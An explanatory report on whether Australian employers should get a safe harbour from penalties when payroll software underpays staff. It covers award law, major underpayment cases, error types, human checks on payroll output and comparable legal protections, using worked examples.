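# Safe harbours for software-caused errors and their effect on human supervision

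## Payroll software and who is liable when the pay is wrong

Payroll software calculates what an employer has to pay its staff. It is a kind of compliance software, which applies legal rules to an organisation's data. Employers in Australia have particular reason to use it, because the legal minimum pay there varies with the industry, the job, the hour and the day of the week. If the software applies one of those rules wrongly, the employer can underpay staff and so break the law, often without knowing it. A software-caused error is a breach that would not have happened if the software had applied the rule correctly to correct data.

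Some Australian business bodies, software firms and officials have proposed a safe harbour for employers whose payroll software gets pay wrong. It would protect them from penalties if they met conditions set in advance, mainly that they had used, in good faith, software that a regulator had tested and accepted. Critics reply that this would remove a reason for people to check the software.

### Modern awards and the software that applies them

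A modern award is a legal instrument that sets minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, makes and amends the country's more than 120 awards. An award sorts workers into classifications, mostly by duties and skill, and sets a minimum rate for each. It also sets penalty rates for weekends and public holidays, higher rates for overtime, a loading for casual staff, and allowances for expenses such as meals or uniforms. Penalty rates are wages, not penalties imposed by a court. The minimum rates usually change every July. In 2026 they rose by 4.75 per cent, according to Kelleher, Chafardet and colleagues (2026), in *Key employment monetary and other changes from 1 July 2026*.

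To turn an award into software, a programmer rewrites each clause as a condition and a result. An invented award might have a base rate of $28 an hour, a 25 per cent loading on Saturdays, time and a half after nine hours in a day, and a $20 meal allowance for anyone who works more than an hour of overtime. If a shop assistant works eleven hours on a Saturday, the program has to find her classification, look up the $28 rate, and split the day into nine ordinary hours and two overtime hours. It then pays the nine at $35 ($315) and the two at $42 ($84) and adds the allowance, for a total of $419. If the program pays the last two hours at the Saturday rate instead, she is underpaid by $14, which is easy to miss on a pay slip. If 3,000 staff each work one such Saturday a fortnight, the employer owes them about $1.1 million after a year.

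Most payroll software could not interpret awards when the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Technology and compliance* described the market in about 2022. Awards had to be interpreted manually, a process the department called "time consuming and prone to error". Vendors now advertise ready-made rules for more than 50 awards, according to Dynamic Business' *Small business groups launch campaign over ‘impossible’ payroll rules*. In May 2021 the government announced a $9.9 million package, part of which was to let developers draw award data straight from the Commission.

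A data feed keeps the rates current, but somebody at the employer usually has to choose which award and classification apply to each worker. In a 2026 case the Federal Court found that Domino's had misled its franchisees about which pay instrument covered their delivery drivers and shop staff. A program that a franchisee had set up on that advice could have worked perfectly and still produced the wrong pay. HHG Legal Group's *Underpayments And Employment Entitlements* (2026), which discusses the case, adds that settings can stay in place after the employees who chose them have left.

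### What an underpayment can cost the employer

Under Australian law, an underpayment can have four consequences, and the heavier ones require proof of the employer's state of mind. The dollar figures below depend on the penalty unit, which Australian statutes use to set fines. It rose from $330 to $364 on 1 July 2026.

| Consequence | What someone has to prove | Does fault matter? | Most that a company with 15 or more staff can face |
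|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay | The employer had to pay an amount and did not | No | The whole shortfall for up to six years before the claim, plus interest |
| Civil penalty | The employer breached the duty to pay | Not for liability, though it can affect the amount | $546,000 per breach, or three times the underpayment if that is more |
| Civil penalty for a serious contravention | The breach, plus knowledge or recklessness | Yes | $5.46 million per breach, or three times the underpayment if that is more |
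| Criminal conviction | The employer intended the conduct and the failure to pay | Yes | A fine of $9.1 million, or three times the underpayment if that is more |

Back pay is wages that an employer owed, did not pay and must still pay. Section 323(1) of the national workplace statute, the *Fair Work Act 2009* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), requires employers to pay what they owe for work in full, in money, and at least monthly. Neither this duty nor its enforcement depends on the employer's intention, knowledge or care. Under section 545, in the Act's volume on compliance (Federal Register of Legislation), a state or territory court can order payment if it is satisfied that the employer had to pay the amount and failed to do so. On application, the court must add interest unless someone shows good cause not to. A worker claiming $100,000 or less can use a small claims procedure,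 in which the rules of evidence do not bind the court.

A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders for breaking the law, on top of back pay and without a criminal conviction. Liability again requires only a breach, not fault. But section 546 lets the court set any penalty it considers appropriate, up to the maximum, so an employer that made an honest mistake might receive a small penalty or none. The maximum per breach is $109,200 for a company with fewer than 15 staff and $21,840 for an individual, according to Astris Law's *Fair Work underpayments and penalties*. Section 557 treats repeated breaches of the same provision as a single breach if they arose from one course of conduct. A court might well apply this to a faulty software rule that ran through a hundred pay cycles, but a company that had already paid a penalty for breaching that provision could not rely on section 557 for later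 breaches.

Actual penalties can fall far below the maximum. The Fair Work Ombudsman, the regulator that enforces the Act, lists two from June 2026 in its *2025 to 2026 litigation outcomes*, one of $33,522 and one of $10,500. In both cases the employer had failed to comply with a compliance notice, a formal demand from an inspector to put a breach right. We can't infer from these two cases what a court would do to an employer whose software had failed. Many underpayments never reach a judge, because the Ombudsman sues only where it has enough evidence and sees a public interest in suing, according to its *Litigation* page.

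The maximum civil penalty rises tenfold for a serious contravention, in which the employer knew it was breaching the provision or was reckless about it. An employer is reckless if it is aware of a substantial risk of a breach and takes that risk when the facts it knows do not justify doing so. A company's knowledge includes express, tacit or implied authorisation of the breach. The employer need not know the exact amount of the shortfall. If a payroll manager has read three complaints about missing overtime and runs the same program unchanged the next fortnight, the company is more likely to face the higher maximum. A serious contravention is harder to prove against an employer that has never looked at the results, because recklessness would require it to be aware that paying staff without any checks carried a substantial risk of a breach.

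Since 1 January 2025 intentional underpayment has also been a crime, with a maximum prison sentence of ten years for individuals. The prosecution must prove that the employer intended both its conduct and the failure to pay in full, but need not prove any state of mind about whether the worker was entitled to the money. An undetected software-caused error falls outside the offence. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Protections for businesses ready as criminal underpayments offence begins* (2025) reassured small firms that the offence covers only intentional underpayment.

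Parliament gave small employers a further protection, but only against prosecution. If the Ombudsman is satisfied that a small employer followed the Voluntary Small Business Wage Compliance Code, it must not refer the underpayment for prosecution. Inspectors can still bring civil proceedings over the same conduct. An employer of any size can report itself and seek a cooperation agreement, under which the Ombudsman may agree not to refer the matter. DLA Piper's *Wage theft is now a criminal offence in Australia* notes that workers and unions can still pursue the wages and civil penalties.

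### Why a software fault does not cancel the debt

The professional press suggests that most underpayments are accidental. INTHEBLACK's *New wage theft legislation in Australia* attributes many to complex laws and awards and to human or payroll-system errors, and HHG Legal Group also blames misunderstanding more often than intent. Neither gives a count, but employers who underpay because of software errors are not rare.

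That employer still owes the money, because section 323 puts the duty on the employer and makes no exception for the cause of the shortfall. The rule is also sound, because the worker has already done the work, did not choose the software and has no contract with its maker. If a bug excused the debt, workers would pay for the vendor's mistakes out of their wages. The employer chose the vendor and may have a claim against it under their contract.

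The Act would seldom make the vendor liable. It extends liability to people "involved" in a breach, and the Ombudsman lists company directors, human resources managers and accountants among those it can sue. But involvement means something like helping to cause the breach or being knowingly concerned in it, so a programmer who misread a clause in good faith would probably not qualify.

Uncorrected payroll errors can build up a large debt. HHG Legal Group traces the underpayments at Wesfarmers Industrial and Safety, a supplier of workplace equipment, to payroll-system errors that the company took on when it acquired other businesses in 2013 and 2014, and then failed to correct. By 2023 seven subsidiaries owed more than $4.8 million to over 3,400 current and former employees, and nobody had to show that the company meant to underpay them. The subsidiaries settled with the Ombudsman through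 an enforceable undertaking, a formal agreement, and also had to pay $1,476,827 in interest, close to a third of the wages owed.

The Act can make franchisors and holding companies liable for underpayments by a franchisee or subsidiary, but not if they took reasonable steps to prevent breaches of that kind. In deciding this, a court may consider, among other things, how they assessed compliance and handled complaints. A direct employer has no equivalent defence to a claim for back pay or to an ordinary civil penalty.

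### The Woolworths and Coles ruling

In September 2025 the Federal Court made the payroll calculation stricter. The Ombudsman and two groups of employees had sued Australia's two big supermarket chains over the pay of about 19,000 salaried managers at Woolworths and 8,700 at Coles (HR Legal, *Set-off clauses, record keeping and compliance*, 2026). The retail award covered these managers, but the chains paid them annual salaries that they expected to exceed the award's requirements, and neither chain kept track of what those requirements were. By the time of the ruling, Woolworths had repaid more than $300 million and Coles more than $7 million.

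Both relied on set-off clauses, contract terms under which salary above the minimum counts towards overtime, penalty rates and similar entitlements. The Woolworths clause, reproduced in Mondaq's *Federal Court ruling limits use of set-off clauses for annual salaries*, averaged pay over 26 weeks, so a surplus in one fortnight could offset a shortfall in another. Justice Perram rejected the averaging because section 323 requires payment in full at least monthly, and the retail award required it weekly or fortnightly. A surplus can therefore only offset entitlements from the same pay period.

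For example, a hypothetical manager on $150,000 a year is paid about $5,769 a fortnight. The award entitles her to $6,100 in a busy fortnight and $5,200 in the next. Over the four weeks she receives $11,538, more than the $11,300 she was entitled to, but the employer still owes her $331 for the first fortnight.

The court held that a salary does not excuse an employer from recording overtime. The employer must record either the number of overtime hours each day or the times at which overtime began and ended, in a form that an inspector can readily access. The chains' clock-in and clock-out data did not meet that standard, because nobody could reliably work out the overtime from it. Under section 557C, an employer that failed to keep a required record and has no reasonable excuse must disprove the worker's allegation, so the chains have to show that managers did not work the hours the managers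 claim.

This means payroll software must run a full award calculation every pay period for employees who used to be paid a flat salary. It also needs better data on hours. Averaging used to hide small mistakes in the calculation, or at least let employers argue that there was no shortfall. Now each mistake is a breach in the pay period when it happens.

Views differ on how hard the ruling is to comply with. The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia, a lobby group, called the result an "impossible payroll burden" and asked for a change in the law. Mondaq's *Should We Lose Sleep Over Wage Compliance In Australia?* found compliance readily achievable, for instance by guaranteeing annual earnings above a high-income threshold (now $190,100), which takes an employee outside the award. Its advice was for private equity investors, though, and that option is of little use to a café owner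 with one salaried manager. The council's own 2025 research, reported by Dynamic Business, found that only 48 per cent of small businesses were aware of recent changes to workplace law. Gadens' *Over and under, under and over* points out that the Ombudsman had already taken the same view of set-off before the ruling. HR Legal expected an appeal when it reviewed the decision in May 2026.

An employer whose software underpaid its staff must make up the shortfall with interest, which mostly returns money it already owed. A civil penalty also punishes the breach and gives employers a reason to prevent the next one. An employer that bought reputable software, entered the right data and got the wrong answer can fairly object that it could not see inside the code. But the ordinary civil penalty is the only punishment that can readily be imposed on an employer unaware that its pay is wrong, because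 heavier punishments require knowledge, recklessness or intention. Should an honest employer pay a penalty for a fault in software it did not write? If it is exempt, what happens to human supervision, the checking of the software's results by people who can notice an error and have the authority to correct it?

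## Types of software error and the human checks that catch them

Whether anyone can catch a payroll error depends largely on how it arose. A payroll officer with the award and a calculator can find a missing Saturday loading, but not an hour of overtime that was never recorded on the timesheet.

### What counts as a software-caused error

A software-caused error is a breach that correct software working on correct data would have prevented, so a bug alone does not count. If a program uses a base rate of $28 where the award requires $30, but the employer has promised its staff $35 and pays it, no one is underpaid. Some breaches by employers that use payroll software do not count either. If the program correctly calculates $419 and the employer pays $300 because it has run out of cash, the software did not cause the breach.

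The definition ignores who was at fault. Suppose a shop assistant has started running her department and now belongs in a higher classification, but her file still shows the old one. The software applies the old rate and gets every sum right. Her underpayment is still a software-caused error, because correct data would have prevented it, though someone drafting a safe harbour might well want to leave this case out. Taken literally, the definition even covers a manager who deletes overtime from the timesheets, so a safe harbour needs a condition such as good faith to exclude him. The wide definition is still useful, because an underpayment looks the same on a pay slip whichever part of the process failed, and in the big Australian cases several parts failed together.

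Suppose a vendor sells a program in which overtime starts after ten hours, and the manual tells shops to change this to nine. An employer skips that page and underpays its staff. The breach meets the definition, and it makes most sense to class it as a wrong setting made by the employer, which had the right instructions and did not follow them. The vendor still deserves some criticism, because it chose a default that it knew was wrong for these customers when it could have left the field blank and forced them to choose.

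### How the pay goes wrong

A coding defect is a mistake in the program itself. Under the invented shop award, a worker is owed $419 for an eleven-hour Saturday, and a program that pays the last two hours at the Saturday rate underpays them by $14. Every customer with that version has the same defect, and only the vendor can fix it.

A program that calculates pay correctly in June can also be wrong in July if its rates are out of date. The 2026 increase of 4.75 per cent would take the $28 rate to $29.33. If the new rates reach the program two fortnights late, a full-time worker on 76 hours a fortnight is underpaid by about $202. The vendor may have released the update late, or the employer may have put off installing it.

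A small mistake in a setting can cause a large error, because one rule often uses the result of another. If the employer sets overtime to start after ten hours instead of nine, the worker loses $7 on the tenth hour. She also loses the $20 meal allowance, which requires more than one hour of overtime, because the program now counts exactly one. Her pay for the day falls to $392.

Wrong input means the rules and settings are correct but the facts about the worker are not. If a supervisor enters ten hours instead of eleven, the program pays $357, which is $62 too little. Misclassifying the worker is another example. Both kinds of mistake contributed when Westpac, one of Australia's biggest banks, underpaid nearly 47,000 current and former staff by more than $50 million between January 2014 and February 2025. According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Westpac signs Enforceable Undertaking after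 underpaying $50 million* (2025), the main causes were failures in the bank's systems, governance and oversight, but input errors and systems that needed manual adjustments also played a part. It is risky to rely too heavily on human checks, because people who correct software by hand can add mistakes of their own.

If a clause is ambiguous, it may be unclear for years whether the software has an error. Suppose the shop assistant works 40 minutes of overtime before her shift and 40 minutes after it. Has she worked "more than an hour of overtime", or does the hour have to be continuous? Lawyers could argue either side, but the programmer has to pick one reading. If a court later picks the other, the employer will have been in breach all along, because a court normally rules on what the clause always meant. Employers that averaged salaries over 26 weeks were in roughly this position after the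 Woolworths and Coles ruling, although the Ombudsman had already rejected their reading.

Generative AI tools, such as chatbots, make a type of error that ordinary payroll software does not, because they usually choose each next word partly at random from the likely ones. The same question about the same Saturday can produce $419 on Monday and $399, without the meal allowance, on Thursday. A coding defect produces the same wrong result every time, so one test of the right kind of shift will expose it, and the vendor can then rerun the corrected program to find everyone the defect affected. A correct answer from a chatbot is much weaker evidence that the next one will be correct. If a tool gets 2 per cent of pay slips wrong at random, someone who checks 50 of them has about a 36 per cent chance of finding no mistake (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times). An employer can avoid this variation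 by using the tool once, to write a rule that ordinary software then applies. A mistake in that rule is a coding defect, which people can test for in the usual way.

### The errors that Wesfarmers took over

The underpayments at Wesfarmers Industrial and Safety show how long wrong settings can last. According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Enforceable Undertaking* (2023), the group inherited errors from the businesses it bought and made new ones when it merged their payroll systems. Its internal review found that the companies had calculated, interpreted or entered entitlements wrongly, so the case mixes several types of error. HHG Legal Group warns that the risk of such errors rises after an acquisition, a restructuring or a change of payroll system, particularly when a firm carries over old settings without reviewing them.

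The errors affected penalty rates, casual loading, leave loading and allowances for laundry, first aid and vehicles under 59 awards and agreements. According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Subsidiaries of Wesfarmers Industrial and Safety sign Enforceable Undertaking* (2023), the underpayments occurred between January 2010 and June 2020. One worker was owed $38,362, but the average was $1,392. For someone employed throughout the ten and a half years, the average would be about $5 a fortnight, which few people would spot on a pay slip.

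The company found the problem almost by accident in early 2019, when testing of a new payroll system turned up anomalies. The last acquisition had been in December 2014, so an employer paying fortnightly would have completed more than a hundred pay runs before the tests. The new system gave the company a second set of results to compare with the first for every worker at once. If staff had copied the old settings across, the two systems would probably have agreed.

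Even then the company struggled to work out what it owed. In October 2019 Wesfarmers (2019) put the amount at about $15 million, including interest, for roughly 6,000 current and former staff. Almost half was superannuation, employers' contributions to workers' retirement funds. The final bill for wages, superannuation and interest was about $6.6 million. The old system was not fully corrected until 30 June 2020, more than a year after the first anomalies.

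The 2019 statement also put the estimated $15 million at less than 1 per cent of the business's payroll for the period. By that measure, the $4.8 million in unpaid wages was at most about a third of one per cent, too little to stand out in a payroll total.

### Forms of human supervision

Human supervision requires both the ability to notice an error and the authority to correct it. A clerk may see that a loading is missing but be unable to get anyone to change the settings, while a director who could order the change may never look at a pay slip. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly define oversight of AI systems as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. In their account, catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. They also warn that badly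 designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

At most employers, a manager already signs off each pay run before the money goes out. She usually sees the total, the number of staff and perhaps a comparison with the previous fortnight.

Exception review is more selective. The software flags pay slips that look unusual, such as when a worker has no recorded hours or her pay has jumped by half, and someone looks into them. This saves a lot of time, but it only finds the kinds of problem that somebody thought to flag. If the flags rely on the same mistaken rule as the pay calculation, they will miss the mistake.

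Recalculating a sample takes longer. A payroll officer picks perhaps twenty pay slips and works each one out by hand from the award. If she copied the overtime threshold from the program's settings instead, she would repeat any mistake in them.

In an independent audit, someone from outside also checks the data. The Wesfarmers undertaking required two such reviews, a year apart, by a reviewer who had not worked on the repayments. Each review had to cover a random 5 per cent of staff or 200 people, whichever was greater, which meant 200 of the 2,921 staff. The reviewer had to check which award or agreement applied to each person and whether the classification was right, then speak directly to at least 15 per cent of them, about 30 people, to confirm their hours. The report went directly to the Ombudsman, and the companies could not see it without permission.

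If a reviewer draws 200 names at random from 2,900, an error that affects 300 workers is almost certain to turn up, but the reviewer will miss an error that affects ten about half the time. The undertaking partly made up for this by allowing the Ombudsman to order a wider review if the sample revealed an underpayment that others probably shared.

Workers can also provide useful information, since they know what hours they worked. They do not count as supervisors on their own, because they cannot correct the payroll. The Wesfarmers companies had to run a hotline for pay questions, try to resolve each one within 30 days, and tell the Ombudsman about any still open after 60 days.

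### Which check catches which error

The table is a judgement based on what each checker gets to see and compare, and it does not report measured detection rates.

| Type of error | Sign-off on each pay run | Review of flagged exceptions | Recalculating a sample by hand | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding defect | Rarely | Only if pay changes sharply | Yes, if the sample includes an affected shift | Yes, if the sample includes an affected shift |
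| Late update after a pay rise | Sometimes, if the approver expects the total to rise | Only if a flag looks for unchanged rates | Yes, if the checker uses the new rates | Yes, but perhaps months later |
| Wrong setting made by the employer | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the checker works from the award | Yes |
| Wrong hours | Rarely | Sometimes, if hours are missing or implausible | No, if the checker relies on the same timesheet | Yes, if the auditor asks the workers |
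| Wrong classification | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the checker looks at the worker's duties | Yes |
| Contestable reading of a clause | No | No | Only if the checker questions the reading | Sometimes, if the auditor knows the law |
| Varying answer from a generative AI tool | Rarely | Sometimes | Only for the pay slips in the sample | Only for the pay slips in the sample |

Sign-off is a poor check here because the approver has nothing independent to compare the result with. Suppose 3,000 full-time staff on $28 an hour cost an employer about $6.4 million a fortnight. If each works one long Saturday and loses $14 to the coding defect, the total is $42,000, or roughly 0.7 per cent, too low. Ordinary changes in rosters and sick leave could easily move the total by more than that. Comparing the total with the previous fortnight's doesn't help either, because that pay run contained the same error.

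An approver can still catch a sudden, large mistake, such as a missing department or a duplicated pay run. Looking longer at the same totals would do little to reveal smaller mistakes, but having someone work out a few pay slips separately would help. Without those separate calculations, the approver is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers have documented in aviation and other fields.

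For most of these errors, the best single check is to recalculate a sample of workers' pay from the award, provided that someone also confirms their hours and duties with them. A small employer could do this for a few people each quarter without a large compliance department.

### Laws that require supervision

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the firm that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. These duties are now due to apply from December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act.

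Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this the only psychological bias that the Act names. They argue that the duty is misplaced, or at least incomplete, because the bias also has causes in the deployer's workplace, which the provider does not control. For example, an employer that gives one clerk an hour to approve 3,000 pay slips makes the bias more likely, whatever warning the vendor displays. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because showing that someone relied too much on a machine often requires knowing the right answer, and many decisions have no clear one. This is less of a problem in payroll, where most pay slips have a right answer.

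The Act probably does not cover ordinary payroll software, because it applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, not to programs that only carry out rules written by people. A generative AI tool would count as AI, but it would be high-risk only if its use were on the Act's list. The employment entry includes recruitment, promotion, dismissal and decisions about the terms of a working relationship. Working out what an award already requires does not obviously decide the terms of anyone's job, although a regulator or court might take a broader view. In any case, the Act would not bind an Australian employer whose payroll has no connection with the EU.

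New South Wales's newer law on software at work, the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026, received assent in February 2026. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also listed "software", but the word was removed over concerns that it might cover email and messaging (L&E Global, 2026). The change probably makes no difference to payroll programs, which are a form of automation. In *AI, Workforce Management and NSW WHS*, Ross Heron, the head of the Australian Payroll Association, tells payroll managers that he interprets the Act as covering integrated payroll systems.

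But the Act protects workers' health and safety and does not regulate their pay. The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its digital systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk. When such a system allocates work, the business must consider whether this creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive monitoring or unlawful discrimination. A business could breach these duties if its rostering program gave someone six eleven-hour shifts in a row, but not merely because its payroll program got the Saturday rate wrong. The bill does not expressly require a human to check a system's results, although a business might find it hard to show that it had managed the risk if nobody ever checked them.

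The law on safety does resemble the law on pay in that blaming the software is no defence. A commentary on Mondaq concludes that employers cannot escape their safety duties by attributing a decision to an automated system or its vendor.

The Act also lets union officials who hold entry permits require a business to help them inspect a digital system, but only when they suspect a breach of safety law. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, this power cannot start until at least a month after the regulator publishes guidelines, and only the provisions for writing those guidelines have begun. LegalVision's *WHS And OHS Regulatory Update* (2026) told businesses in July 2026 that the power had started, but SafeWork NSW's account is safer to follow because the regulator has to write the guidelines and has planned three rounds of consultation on them. Nationally,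 a review of the model safety laws left AI and digital systems as an area to monitor, according to Holding Redlich's *Five Key Recommendations For Work Health And Safety Laws* (2026).

The *Fair Work Act* does not expressly require employers to check their payroll software. Their main legal reason to check is that they are liable for the errors they miss.

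## What a safe harbour is and how it differs from other defences

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a person from a stated legal consequence if they meet conditions set in advance. For an employer with faulty payroll software, that consequence would usually be a civil penalty. Lawyers, regulators and lobby groups also use the term for rules that work differently, and the differences affect how much an employer pays and whether its workers get their wages.

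### The five parts of a safe harbour

Australian company law has a clear example of a safe harbour outside payroll. Directors can be personally liable for debts their company takes on while it is insolvent (unable to pay what it owes). In 2017 Parliament added a safe harbour to encourage directors to try to rescue struggling companies. The Business Council of Australia, which lobbies for large companies, describes the rule in its 2019 submission, *BCA response to Discussion Paper*.

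Only directors can use the protection, not the company itself. They must already be working on a plan that is reasonably likely to turn out better than handing the company to an administrator or liquidator. Whether they kept proper financial records and took qualified advice is relevant. The protection removes their personal liability for the new debts, but the company still owes its creditors. The protection ends if the directors fail to act on the plan within a reasonable time, and they cannot use it while the company is late in paying its employees' entitlements.

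A payroll safe harbour would need the same five parts. The employer would still owe the back pay, and the rule would have to specify what ends the protection. Otherwise an employer could read a worker's complaint, leave the program running and stay protected. The hardest part to draft is probably what the employer must do beforehand. That requirement has to be clear enough for a shop owner to tell whether she has met it, and demanding enough to help her staff.

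### Protection from criminal referral

The *Fair Work Act*'s provisions on criminal underpayment already contain two "safe harbours", a term the Fair Work Ombudsman, Anna Booth, used in a speech reported in Master Electricians Australia's *Forthcoming code aims to prevent criminal charges* (2024). ACCI, an employers' association, identifies them as the Voluntary Small Business Wage Compliance Code and the cooperation agreements for employers that report themselves.

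The Code, set out in the Australian Government's *Voluntary Small Business Wage Compliance Code Declaration 2024* (2024), covers employers with fewer than 15 employees. Its one condition is that the underpayment was not intentional. It lists matters that may help to show this, such as reasonable efforts to find the right rate or advice from a reliable source. "Payroll processing services" count as a reliable source, though it is unclear whether that includes a program the employer runs itself. An error in payroll processes is also relevant, as is a reasonable but incorrect reading of an award, which could help a shop that guessed wrong about whether overtime before and after a shift is added together.

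The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Voluntary Small Business Wage Compliance Code* says it is not a checklist and that inspectors will look at the overall picture, so no single item on the list is compulsory. The Ombudsman gives the employer its decision in writing, and a favourable decision rules out only a referral for prosecution. No clause sets out what ends the protection, but the Ombudsman can consider how the employer responded once it learned of the problem. An employer that kept underpaying after that would struggle to argue that the later underpayments were unintentional.

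The Code protects employers from less than it seems to, because an honest mistake is not a crime anyway. It mainly offers reassurance by providing a written decision before any prosecutor is involved, which could matter a great deal to a small business owner who is afraid of prison. But she can't check a list beforehand and know she is safe, because the Ombudsman judges her intentions afterwards.

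### A café that underpays its staff by $40 a week

A hypothetical café shows how much the drafting matters. Its payroll software underpays each of 20 workers by $40 a week for 60 weeks, so the café owes $48,000 in back pay, or $2,400 per worker. Finding the fault, correcting the software and recalculating the old pay costs another $10,000. If a court would also order a civil penalty of $60,000, the café pays $118,000 in total, before interest and legal fees. The workers receive $48,000, assuming the penalty goes to the government.

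The Code would not help this café. With 20 workers it is normally too big to qualify, although the Act does not count irregular casual staff. Even if the café qualified, it would still owe all three sums. A safe harbour from the civil penalty would cut its bill to $58,000, and the workers would still receive $48,000.

### Rules that resemble a safe harbour

An immunity protects people because of who they are, usually whatever they have done. A diplomat immune from prosecution, for example, does not have to show that she was careful. Section 259 of Title 29 of the U.S. Code, *Reliance in future on administrative rulings, etc.*, goes almost as far for American employers, although it sets conditions. An employer is not liable for unpaid minimum wages or overtime under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law, if it proves that it relied in good faith on a written ruling, approval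 or interpretation from the head of the federal Wage and Hour Division and acted in line with it. Employers can also rely on the agency's established enforcement practice towards their class of employers. The protection covers back pay as well as punishment, and it applies even if a court later finds the ruling invalid.

If such a ruling had wrongly confirmed that the $40 was not due, the café would pay only the $10,000 for putting things right, and its workers would receive nothing. The best argument for the rule is that an employer should be able to do what the government told it to do, but the rule is hard on workers, who did not write the ruling either. The argument does not apply to a software vendor's assurance, and section 259 does not cover one.

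A reasonable-care defence depends on whether the defendant behaved as a careful person would, and a court usually decides that after the breach. The franchisor's reasonable-steps defence is an example. Such tests can be strict or lenient, as the law on sham contracting (passing off an employee as an independent contractor) shows. In 2019 an employer had a defence if it did not know that the worker was an employee and was not reckless about it. The Business Council of Australia opposed an objective test, which it thought unreasonable for employers that had made genuine errors. Parliament has since adopted an objective test, so the employer must now have reasonably believed that the worker was a contractor. A café owner who trusted her software and never looked at a pay slip would probably pass the old kind of test but might well fail the new kind.

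The defence also gives her less certainty than a safe harbour would, because she will not know whether she did enough until the court rules. However, the court can consider facts that no drafter thought to list, such as a complaint pinned to the staff noticeboard.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the law draws in someone's favour until the other side proves otherwise. Section 557C of the *Fair Work Act*, which applied against Woolworths and Coles, works this way for workers whose employer failed to keep proper records. A presumption in favour of employers might treat the café as having taken reasonable care because it used tested software. The café would then avoid the penalty only if reasonable care were a defence and nobody could prove it had been careless. Proving that might be hard, since the café holds most of the evidence about its own checks. A presumption that the pay was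 correct would be much easier to rebut, because anyone could compare a pay slip with the award and find the missing $40.

A mitigating factor lowers a penalty without excusing the breach. Australian courts can already consider such factors, and the Business Council argued in 2019 that the law did not need to set them out in more detail. If a court halved the penalty because the café had made an honest mistake, the café would pay $88,000.

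Section 260 of the same American title gives similar relief from liquidated damages, an extra sum that an employer can owe its workers, up to the amount of the unpaid wages. If the employer shows good faith and reasonable grounds for believing it was obeying the law, the court may award all, part or none of the extra sum. Federal civil penalties are for wilful or repeated violations, so one would be unlikely for a first honest mistake, according to Gizzo (2026), in *Written Testimony of Matthew Paul Gizzo*, evidence to Congress from a lawyer who advises employers. In the café's case, the workers would receive between $48,000 and $96,000, depending on how much of the extra sum the court awarded. Relief under section 260 therefore comes at the workers' expense, whereas relief from an Australian civil penalty mostly costs the government.

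An amnesty for self-reporting protects people who come forward after breaking the law. The Business Council proposed something close to this in 2019. An employer would have to show that the breach was inadvertent, report it promptly, repay current and former staff with interest, and improve its systems. The Ombudsman could then grant "safe harbour status" and would not demand a contrition payment, which it expected from self-reporting employers on top of back pay. The council complained that these payments could exceed what a court would have ordered. An enforceable undertaking would set out the employer's obligations, and the Ombudsman could revoke the status if new evidence showed that the employer had not met the criteria or had stopped meeting them.

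The council distinguished its scheme from an amnesty, which it described as typically a temporary grace period. The scheme would be permanent, and its conditions would be known in advance. But an employer would meet almost all of those conditions after the breach, and the criteria did not require it to have checked its payroll beforehand. The council did not explain whether a union could still ask a court for a penalty.

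The United States has a working version, the Payroll Audit Independent Determination program, which the Department of Labor relaunched in July 2025. Employers audit their own pay, report violations to the department and pay the back wages, without liquidated damages or civil penalties. Gizzo takes the program as evidence that employers will correct mistakes if they have a viable way to do so. However, its first run, launched in 2018, recovered only US$11 million, while the Wage and Hour Division recovered more than US$259 million in the 2025 fiscal year alone.

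A regulator can also promise not to pursue people, without any change in the law. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) has done this for Payday Super, which since 1 July 2026 has required superannuation contributions to reach a worker's fund within seven business days of payday. According to *Getting it right* (2026), the ATO will not spend resources on reviewing low-risk employers in the first year. These are employers that tried to pay the right amount on time, corrected any problem as soon as reasonably practicable and left nothing owing.

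The promise has limited legal force. The ATO's formal guideline does not change how the office interprets the law, and DBA Lawyers' *Payday Super ATO's Practical Compliance Guideline PCG 2026/1* warns that the office must still apply the law if it reviews an employer. Most employees covered by the national employment standards can also sue for unpaid super, unless the ATO has already started proceedings. Tse (2026), in *Further relief needed for genuine employers under Payday Super*, reported that the Tax Institute, a professional body, had a similar complaint and wanted more certainty in the legislation. However, in Dynamic Business' *How the ATO will assess your business under new payday superannuation rules*, the head of the payroll software firm MYOB praised the draft guideline for its balance.

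DBA Lawyers mentions a proposal that would have given employers firmer protection. The government would have certified clearing houses, which pass an employer's contributions on to its workers' funds, and a contribution would have counted as paid once it reached a certified clearing house. The employer would then have met its duty, so a worker whose money arrived late would have had no grounds to sue the employer.

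The ATO's approach covers super, not wages, so it would not protect the café from a penalty for the missing $40. However, one of the ATO's scenarios is close to the café's mistake. An employer that finds it failed to pay an allowance that counts towards super should pay the allowance in the next pay period. The super on it falls due seven business days later, and the ATO would take no action.

The table applies each rule to the café, using the same sums for the American rules. The café's total always includes the $10,000 for correcting the error. The rows for a safe harbour, a defence and a presumption assume that each protects against the civil penalty only.

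| Rule | What decides the result | The café pays | The workers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing beyond the breach | $118,000 | $48,000 |
| Small business code | The café is too big, and the Code covers only criminal referral | $118,000 | $48,000 |
| Safe harbour from the civil penalty | Whether the café met the conditions | $58,000 if it did, $118,000 if not | $48,000 |
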